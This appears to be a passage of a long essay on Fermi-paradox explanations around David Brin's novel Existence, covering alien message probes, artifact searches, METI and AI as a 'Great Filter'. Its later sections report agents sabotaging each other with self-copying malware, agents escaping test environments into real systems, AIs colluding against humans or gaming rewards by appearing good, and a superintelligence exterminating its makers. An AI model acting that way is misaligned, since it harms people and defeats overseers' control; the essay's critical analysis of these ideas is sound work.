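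The problem extends to every civilization that arose before the crystals became common. In the illustration, the chain took 340 million years to reach a million hosts at a time. Most published estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes are shorter, so one early civilization that sent out such probes could have filled it first, unless they were as slow as Voyager. Brin's mechanism therefore has to be combined with another explanation, such as a scarcity of early civilizations. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes one candidate from Milan Ćirković, in which gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions of radiation, repeatedly set back life across the galaxy. Other civilizations might then have had no more time to develop than we have, but the bursts would also have left the crystals less time to spread.

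Self-replicating probes would leave a crystal even less time to silence its host. They keep working after their makers die, so Ellery argues that no disaster that ends civilizations can explain why the probes are missing. A crystal that ruined its host a year after the host launched such probes would be too late to stop them. In discussing the Great Filter, Ellery's 2025 paper cites arguments that self-replication technology is not itself a filter, and adds that any filter that comes after this technology has no bearing on the Fermi paradox.

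The crystals therefore have their best chance after a species reaches orbit but before it can build self-replicating probes. Wiley expects such probes within 200 to 500 years of a species' technological rise, while Ellery considers them imminent for humanity. A crystal waiting in orbit is well placed to catch a species in this period, because its finders will have only just reached space. This seems to be the strongest feature of Brin's design, although the crystals would have to succeed almost every time.

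### What a search could find

If crystals silenced the galaxy by making repeated offers, our solar system should contain many of them. With the invented numbers, at least 400 must arrive in each system with toolmakers for each civilization to find 20 that work. They should differ in age and manufacture because different hosts built them, and many should be broken. There should be no mines or factories nearby, because crystals do not build anything. If a thorough search found no crystals, that would be strong evidence against crystals as the filter, but weaker evidence against a rarer kind that spreads without silencing anyone.

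No search so far comes close to that standard. Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes searched near two points in the Moon's orbit where the gravity of the Earth and Moon helps hold objects in place, and found nothing down to the 14th magnitude. A dark object a meter long at that distance would be a few hundred times too faint for that search to detect. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon at half a meter per pixel, so a meter-long crystal would be two pixels long and a football-sized one would not fill one pixel. Ellery cites an estimate that finding human-sized artifacts on the 10,000 or so candidate carbon-rich asteroids would take images with 10-centimeter pixels.

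Software can help search the large number of images. According to Ellery, one program that learned what ordinary lunar ground looks like picked out the Apollo 15 lander as an anomaly, and other methods have flagged crash and landing sites. An older automated method marked parts of Mars as possibly artificial, so false alarms are a risk. Ellery considers the Earth and Moon mapped well enough to rule out artifacts on the surface, but not buried ones. The maps may be good enough to rule out a factory on the surface, but hardly something as small as a crystal. Impacts churn the lunar soil and would bury most surface objects within 40 to 80 million years, so anything that landed on the Moon in the time of the dinosaurs is probably underground now.

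Self-replicating probes should leave different traces, though not necessarily obvious ones. Ellery worked through the chemistry of mining asteroids and found that an efficient probe would waste very little and that most of its by-products would look like natural minerals and clays. Porcelain would be a clear exception. Ellery considers the Moon a more promising place to look, because its gravity makes manufacturing easier. If probes built nuclear reactors there, they would have left unusual ratios of thorium to certain isotopes of neodymium or barium.

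Ellery also suggests that a probe might have left a gift in exchange for the materials it took, burying it with metal-rich asteroid debris on the Moon, where only a species with serious mining equipment would find it. The obvious gift would be a universal constructor, a machine that can build any other machine, including copies of itself. Ellery presents this as fair trade and a gesture of goodwill, but a reader of *Existence* would probably worry about what else the machine was programmed to build.

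Wiley thinks that if our galaxy has other civilizations, undiscovered probes are the most convincing explanation for the lack of evidence for them, and recommends searching the solar system more aggressively. Wiley doubts that millions of probes could have gone unnoticed, but a few hundred crystals would be much easier to miss.

The idea can also be tested against other galaxies. The novel's crystals aim at nearby planets, and one traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 25 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Each galaxy would therefore probably need its own line of crystals, and some lines would fail early by bad luck. A few galaxies should then be full of civilizations. If those civilizations captured most of their starlight, their waste heat would make the whole galaxy glow in the infrared. Ellery reports that astronomers have seen no such galaxy.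 Either civilizations on that scale are hard to see, or something more reliable than persuasion keeps them rare.

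## Brin's essays and the debate over AI as a filter, 2012 to 2026

### A catalogue and a favourite

Outside his fiction, Brin has mostly declined to say which explanation of the Fermi paradox is right. He told Lightspeed in 2012 that he saw no reason to leap to conclusions "in the only scientific topic without any subject matter", and thought it more useful to keep a catalogue. His 1983 paper listed about 70 explanations, and he knew of 30 or 40 more by the time *Existence* came out. The novel dramatizes one of them at length, but that doesn't mean he thinks it is the right one.

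Brin's favourite explanation at the time was ocean worlds, where intelligent species would lack the dry land they needed to develop spaceflight. He liked it partly because it was cheerful, since humans would find interesting neighbours who couldn't boss us around. He claimed only that it might greatly reduce the number of spacefaring species. To explain the silence on its own, it would have to reduce that number much further. If a million planets had produced intelligent life and only one in 1,000 had enough dry land, a thousand species could still have built starships.

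Brin also seems to have changed his mind about intelligence. In 1983 he did not consider it the bottleneck, but in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, an essay he prepared for a 2010 debate at the Royal Society and published in 2014, he suggested that it might be. Monkeys, parrots, crows, sea lions and octopuses show some skill with tools or language, but they seem to reach a limit just below the level of dolphins and apes. If there are strong evolutionary reasons for that limit, humans could be a rare exception, perhaps the only one in the galaxy.

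The same essay suggests that people choose explanations to suit their hopes. Those who think humanity is alone tend to be cheerful, because in their view the hard step is behind us and the galaxy is open to us. SETI researchers want a crowded galaxy, so they have to explain the silence by supposing that civilizations die young or can't travel. Hopes may also draw people to the ocean-worlds explanation.

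### The case against calling out

Brin's firmest position concerns METI, the deliberate sending of messages to possible civilizations. He served on the committee that drafted two sets of guidelines for SETI researchers around 1990. Under the first, anyone who detects an alien signal should hold international consultations before replying. The second originally included the same recommendation for anyone planning to transmit unprompted. A later committee dropped that recommendation, and Brin resigned from his SETI posts in protest.

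Brin mainly argues that a few radio astronomers have no right to take a risk on behalf of everyone else. Older civilizations are apparently keeping quiet, and they may know something we don't. Brin considers an invasion unlikely, but he points out that other kinds of harm are physically possible. A rocket travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could devastate a planet by hitting it, and a probe already in the solar system could steer asteroids towards Earth or meddle in our computer networks and politics.

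Supporters of METI often reply that our television and radar have already given us away. Brin answers that ordinary broadcasts, even those from the 1980s, our loudest decade, fade into the background noise within a fairly short distance. He adds that people who really believed aliens had noticed us would have little reason to transmit. But some accidental signals are much stronger than television, which weakens his first answer. In a 2014 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Hanson cited an estimate that such signals, mostly from radar used to study planets and asteroids, have reached about a million times as many possible aliens as deliberate messages have. He concluded that we should worry about that radar too.

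Hanson otherwise agreed with Brin, and gave a rough way to decide whether to transmit. He guessed that the harm from being exterminated would be at least 1,000 times the benefit of helpful information from friendly aliens. He also guessed that a message is less than 100 times as likely to bring help as to bring destruction. If both guesses are right, the expected harm of transmitting outweighs the expected benefit. Nobody has evidence for either number, but Hanson's point about who decides doesn't depend on them. If each group can choose for itself, those most optimistic about aliens will transmit, whatever everyone else thinks.

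Douglas Vakoch of the SETI Institute defended transmitting. He argued that an old civilization would be better at deciphering our message than we would be at deciphering theirs, and that aliens who already watch us might answer only a deliberate greeting. He also complained that nobody had defined "international discussion", and doubted that the United Nations would find time for the subject before anyone had detected a signal. The missing definition seems to be the weak point in Brin's proposal. Brin wanted a large public debate among many disciplines, modelled on the meetings at which geneticists agreed on safety rules for their experiments, but he deliberately left its form open and gave no way to tell when it would be over.

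Brin's reply to Vakoch is one of the few places where he connects this dispute to the novel. He said that *Existence* works through the case of watchers who wait for a deliberate greeting, and that people had already tried sending one. In 1996 the anthropologist Allen Tough set up a website inviting any alien probe that could read the internet to reveal itself. Brin wrote thirteen messages for it, based on different reasons a probe might stay silent, and later used this work on machine motives in the novel. Tough received no reply that he could verify, which is evidence against probes that read the web and would accept an invitation, but not against dormant objects like the novel's crystals.

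### Feudalism and slow growth

Brin's lead essay for the Cato Unbound exchange, *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, offers another explanation for the silence. In most human societies with farming and metal tools, a small hereditary class ruled over poor and ignorant masses. Brin thinks evolution favours this pattern, because men who seized power left more children and passed their power on to them. The rulers suppressed competition from below, and science stagnated. He regards the last two centuries of markets, democracy and open science as an unstable exception. If other intelligent species follow the same pattern, their rulers may never allow spaceflight, for fear that it would upset the social order. Brin ranked this explanation among his ten best.

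In his response, *Slow Growth Is Plenty Fast*, Hanson accepts that innovation was slower before the industrial revolution but denies that it was slow enough to matter. A thousand doublings of an economy would multiply its capacity by about $10^{300}$, while the visible universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Long before the last doubling, a civilization would be as advanced as physics allows.

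| Era of human history | Time for one doubling | Time for a thousand doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 250 million years |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| Industry | 15 years | 15,000 years |

Even a species that never grew faster than human foragers would need only a small part of the universe's 13 billion years. Hanson also doubted that inequality holds back innovation much. He cited research finding that privately owned firms, which usually depend on concentrated wealth, invest a 2.5 times larger share of their assets than publicly traded ones.

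Hanson's table of growth rates does not fully answer Brin, because a ruling class could let the economy grow and still forbid starships. But the ban would have to last. A society with only a 1 percent chance of breaking free in each 10,000 years would have a 63 percent chance of doing so within a million years. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow added in the same exchange that a species whose young hatch on their own, like frogs, might not know whose children are whose, so it could hardly develop hereditary rule. So feudalism may delay many civilizations, but it is unlikely to have stopped all of them.

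### Rival AIs as a safeguard

Brin's essays on AI rely on the same view of history. The full title of a 2022 talk, *David Brin on Artificial Intelligence Risks and Competition, Great Filters*, pairs AI with the Fermi paradox. But his most detailed proposals are about AI on Earth.

In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (Wired, 2023), Brin argued that the most powerful AIs need separate identities. In his summary of the essay, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he says that nearly everyone in the field expects AI to take one of three forms: a servant of a company or government, a formless mass that spreads everywhere, or a single all-powerful machine like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He thinks all three lead to disaster. Elsewhere, he describes the spreading mass as AIs that copy themselves freely and mutate until nobody controls them.

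His alternative starts from the problem of controlling powerful people. In Brin's view only one method has ever worked, and that imperfectly, which is to make the powerful compete under rules so that they expose one another's cheating. Markets, democracy, science, courts and sports all do this. Humans may be unable to catch a superhuman AI that cheats, but another AI of similar ability might. Brin sets three conditions:

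1. The top AIs must be distinct individuals, since a rivalry needs rivals. The Wired essay would have each one register under a true name and keep the core of its identity, its "soul", in a particular piece of hardware.
2. An AI must gain something by exposing a rival's faults, such as more memory, processing power or access to resources in the physical world.
3. AIs that become more capable and also behave well should be allowed to reproduce, by splitting into smaller AIs so that none grows too large for fair competition.

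The nonfiction book *AIlien Minds* (2026) develops the proposal. On his page for the book, Brin criticizes those who rely on regulation, kill switches or ethics lessons, and says earlier upheavals, from writing to the internet, offer better guidance. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), where he comments on a chatbot's summary, he identifies the incentives for mutual accountability as the heart of the book. He wants them to keep working even after companies and governments have lost control. He also suggests an AI should have to earn the right to call itself "I", after criticism from its peers.

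The main objection is that the AIs might cooperate against us instead. Two rivals with much in common could gain more by sharing the world's computers than by reporting each other to humans. When others have worried that AIs would evade scrutiny, Brin has replied that human society is also full of clever criminals. That is true, but human criminals need other people's labour and consent, and superhuman AIs might not. It is also unclear who would hand out the rewards once companies and governments had lost control. Brin hopes that the AIs would see the benefits of fair competition and improve on it. He admits that some will cheat, and says that "there comes a point when you must trust your children," which would leave the safeguard dependent on the good judgement of the AIs it was supposed to restrain.

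Giving AIs separate identities is also difficult. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge at will, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances running on different models. Punishment means little to an AI that has already copied itself elsewhere. Tying identity to a piece of hardware is meant to solve this, but somebody would have to detect and exclude every unregistered AI. Rewarding good behaviour with offspring would also favour AIs that are good at appearing to behave well.

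### Are AI agents already reproducing?

In August 2026, Brin (2026) claimed in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* that some AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were already escaping from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, "grabbing resources and reproducing". He compared current agents to wolves and complained that nobody was breeding dogs to hold them off.

His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave three agents the same software project and incompatible instructions, without telling them about one another. Each agent assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another with self-copying malware. Brin also linked to news reports that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped their test environments during security evaluations and broken into real companies' systems.

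This evidence supports only part of the claim. Agents have reached computers outside their tests, and they have written programs that replicate. But malware that copies itself is much smaller than the model that wrote it, and in the experiment it spread within a project that researchers had set up. To show that agents are reproducing in the wild, Brin would need to cite copies of them that are acquiring processing power and starting further copies on computers their makers don't control, and his post cites none.

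The experiment also has mixed implications for his remedy. Rivalry without rules led to sabotage, as Brin would expect, and Anthropic's researchers noted that the agents lacked the norms and reputations that restrain people. The experiment did not test whether rewarding agents for exposing cheats would make the agents behave better. Brin remarks that agents can work together when they have prey to share. If that prey were humanity, their cooperation would be the main objection to his proposal.

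### Garrett's short-lived civilizations

In the Cato Unbound essay, Brin mentioned rebellious AI only in passing, as one modern update to Carl Sagan's idea that aggressive species destroy themselves. A decade later, the astronomer Garrett (2024) made AI the whole explanation for the Fermi paradox in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*.

Garrett argues that AI improves much faster than a species can settle other planets, because AI is mostly a matter of computation, while settlement requires energy, materials and ways to keep people alive. A species is therefore likely to build artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond its own abilities, while it still lives on one planet. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons and start a nuclear war that neither side intended. A superintelligence might also decide that its makers use too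 much space and energy, and kill them with an engineered virus. Only a species spread over several planets could lose one and learn from the disaster.

Garrett concludes that civilizations last about 100 to 200 years after they become detectable by radio. He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation with optimistic values for the other factors. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1, and those for life, intelligence and technology to another 0.1, so the number of civilizations in the galaxy at any one time is

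$N \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01L$

which gives one or two. Searches that can examine only small parts of the sky would probably miss so few.

The lifetime is an assumption about how long the dangerous period lasts, since nobody has observed a civilization destroyed by AI. Garrett notes that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude smaller for the factors involving life. With those values, the galaxy would be almost empty even if civilizations lasted a very long time, and we could infer nothing about AI from the silence.

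The optimistic values imply one new civilization every 100 years, or about 100 million over the galaxy's 10 billion years. If AI is the filter, it must have stopped practically all of them before any could spread. Even if only one in a million escaped it, about 100 could have spread. Garrett is right that short-lived civilizations would explain a lack of radio signals, but the lack of colonies and probes is much harder to explain this way.

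### Why the AI itself should be visible

Another objection to Garrett's filter is that an AI able to destroy its makers should also be able to replace them. It would need no air or food and could shut itself down for a journey of thousands of years. A superintelligence that killed its makers to free up energy and space would have reason to look for more of both among the stars. The galaxy would then be full of machines instead of living beings, and we would still expect to see them.

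Garrett acknowledges that machine civilizations would be well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of civilizations that use the energy of whole stars or galaxies as further evidence of a filter, and supposes that AI disasters destroy both the makers and their machines. That is plausible for a nuclear war in which the AI still depends on human power stations and factories, but much less plausible for the engineered virus, which would leave the superintelligence unharmed. AI disasters could explain the silence only if nearly all of them also destroyed the AI.

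Expansion might also be hard to see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers civilizations whose machines can maintain and extend an industry away from the home planet with little help from living beings. Ivliev estimates very roughly that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this stage. A civilization that reaches it can send probes to other stars using very little of its energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. For a civilization that used $10^{16}$ watts, launching one such probe a year would take about one seven-billionth of its energy. At that rate, probes would reach all of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years after about 10,000 years, plus the travel time.

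Ivliev thinks at least some civilizations would do this as insurance. If p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would wipe out a civilization living in one place, V the value it puts on surviving, and c the cost of backups elsewhere, then backups are worthwhile when

$pV > c$

The condition is easy to meet when c is tiny, but it assumes that a backup would work and that the civilization cares about very distant dangers. Ivliev uses the condition to answer the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AIs would reject prestige and romance as reasons to expand. An AI could reject empires and still want copies of its knowledge and its makers' genomes near other stars. Only one civilization has to reason this way for expansion to begin.

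Ivliev expects such expansion to be quiet, with small probes that stay dormant for long periods, make a limited number of copies and leave living planets alone. He concludes that no old civilization within reach of us ever reached that stage, because otherwise we should find at least a few of its machines. The filter would then lie before autonomous space industry, one step later than Garrett places it.

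These two claims are in some tension. The quieter the probes are, the less we learn from not having seen them, and Ivliev agrees that searches for artifacts in the solar system are underdeveloped. His argument about diversity also weakens the claim that expansion would be quiet. If a few civilizations will always choose to expand when most do not, a few should also choose to expand loudly, so quietness can explain why a particular machine civilization might escape notice but not why all of them would.

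### How far the crystals escape the objection

The novel's crystals avoid the problem better than Garrett's superintelligence does because they have no factories. A host that collapses leaves behind only small, inactive objects drifting towards other stars, so the crystals can spread through a galaxy without filling it with machines that we would notice.

Their escape is incomplete because a host civilization that launches millions of crystals needs highly automated factories and powerful lasers, and it must know how to turn its own people into software. If the living population died out, its emulated minds could keep the factories running, leaving a machine civilization able to spread visibly.

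Natural selection would make this more likely. If the passengers of one crystal persuaded their host civilization to hand over its factories before it collapsed, they could build copies themselves in any system with raw materials, without waiting millions of years for toolmakers. This line would spread as fast as other self-replicating probes and soon outnumber the crystals that wait for hosts. Brin's messengers stay quiet only if taking over a host's industry is very difficult, which seems unlikely for minds that can talk a whole civilization into ruin.

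### Who cites the novel

The novel has had little visible influence on the research on AI as a filter. The only work by Brin that Garrett cites is his 1983 article, as the source of the term "Great Silence". Ivliev cites nothing by Brin, although his 37 references include Bracewell, Hart, Tipler and Hanson. Neither paper considers messengers that depend on a host. These are only two papers, so others may cite the novel.

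Brin includes *Existence* in the reference lists of both his METI essay and his Cato Unbound essay, where he says that one of the novel's major topics is the danger that excessive caution will bring science to a halt. He uses the novel less in his writing on AI. The 2023 post compares a device that turns brain activity into text with another of his novels, *Kiln People*, and neither that post nor the one on escaped agents mentions the crystals.

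The closest parallel to Existence that Brin has pointed out is a paper in which Jonathan Starling and Duncan Forgan suggest modelling the spread of civilizations with the mathematics of infectious parasites. Brin recommended the paper in a late addition to the METI essay, writing that it "eerily replicates my logic in EXISTENCE". His comparison does not show that Starling and Forgan drew on the novel.
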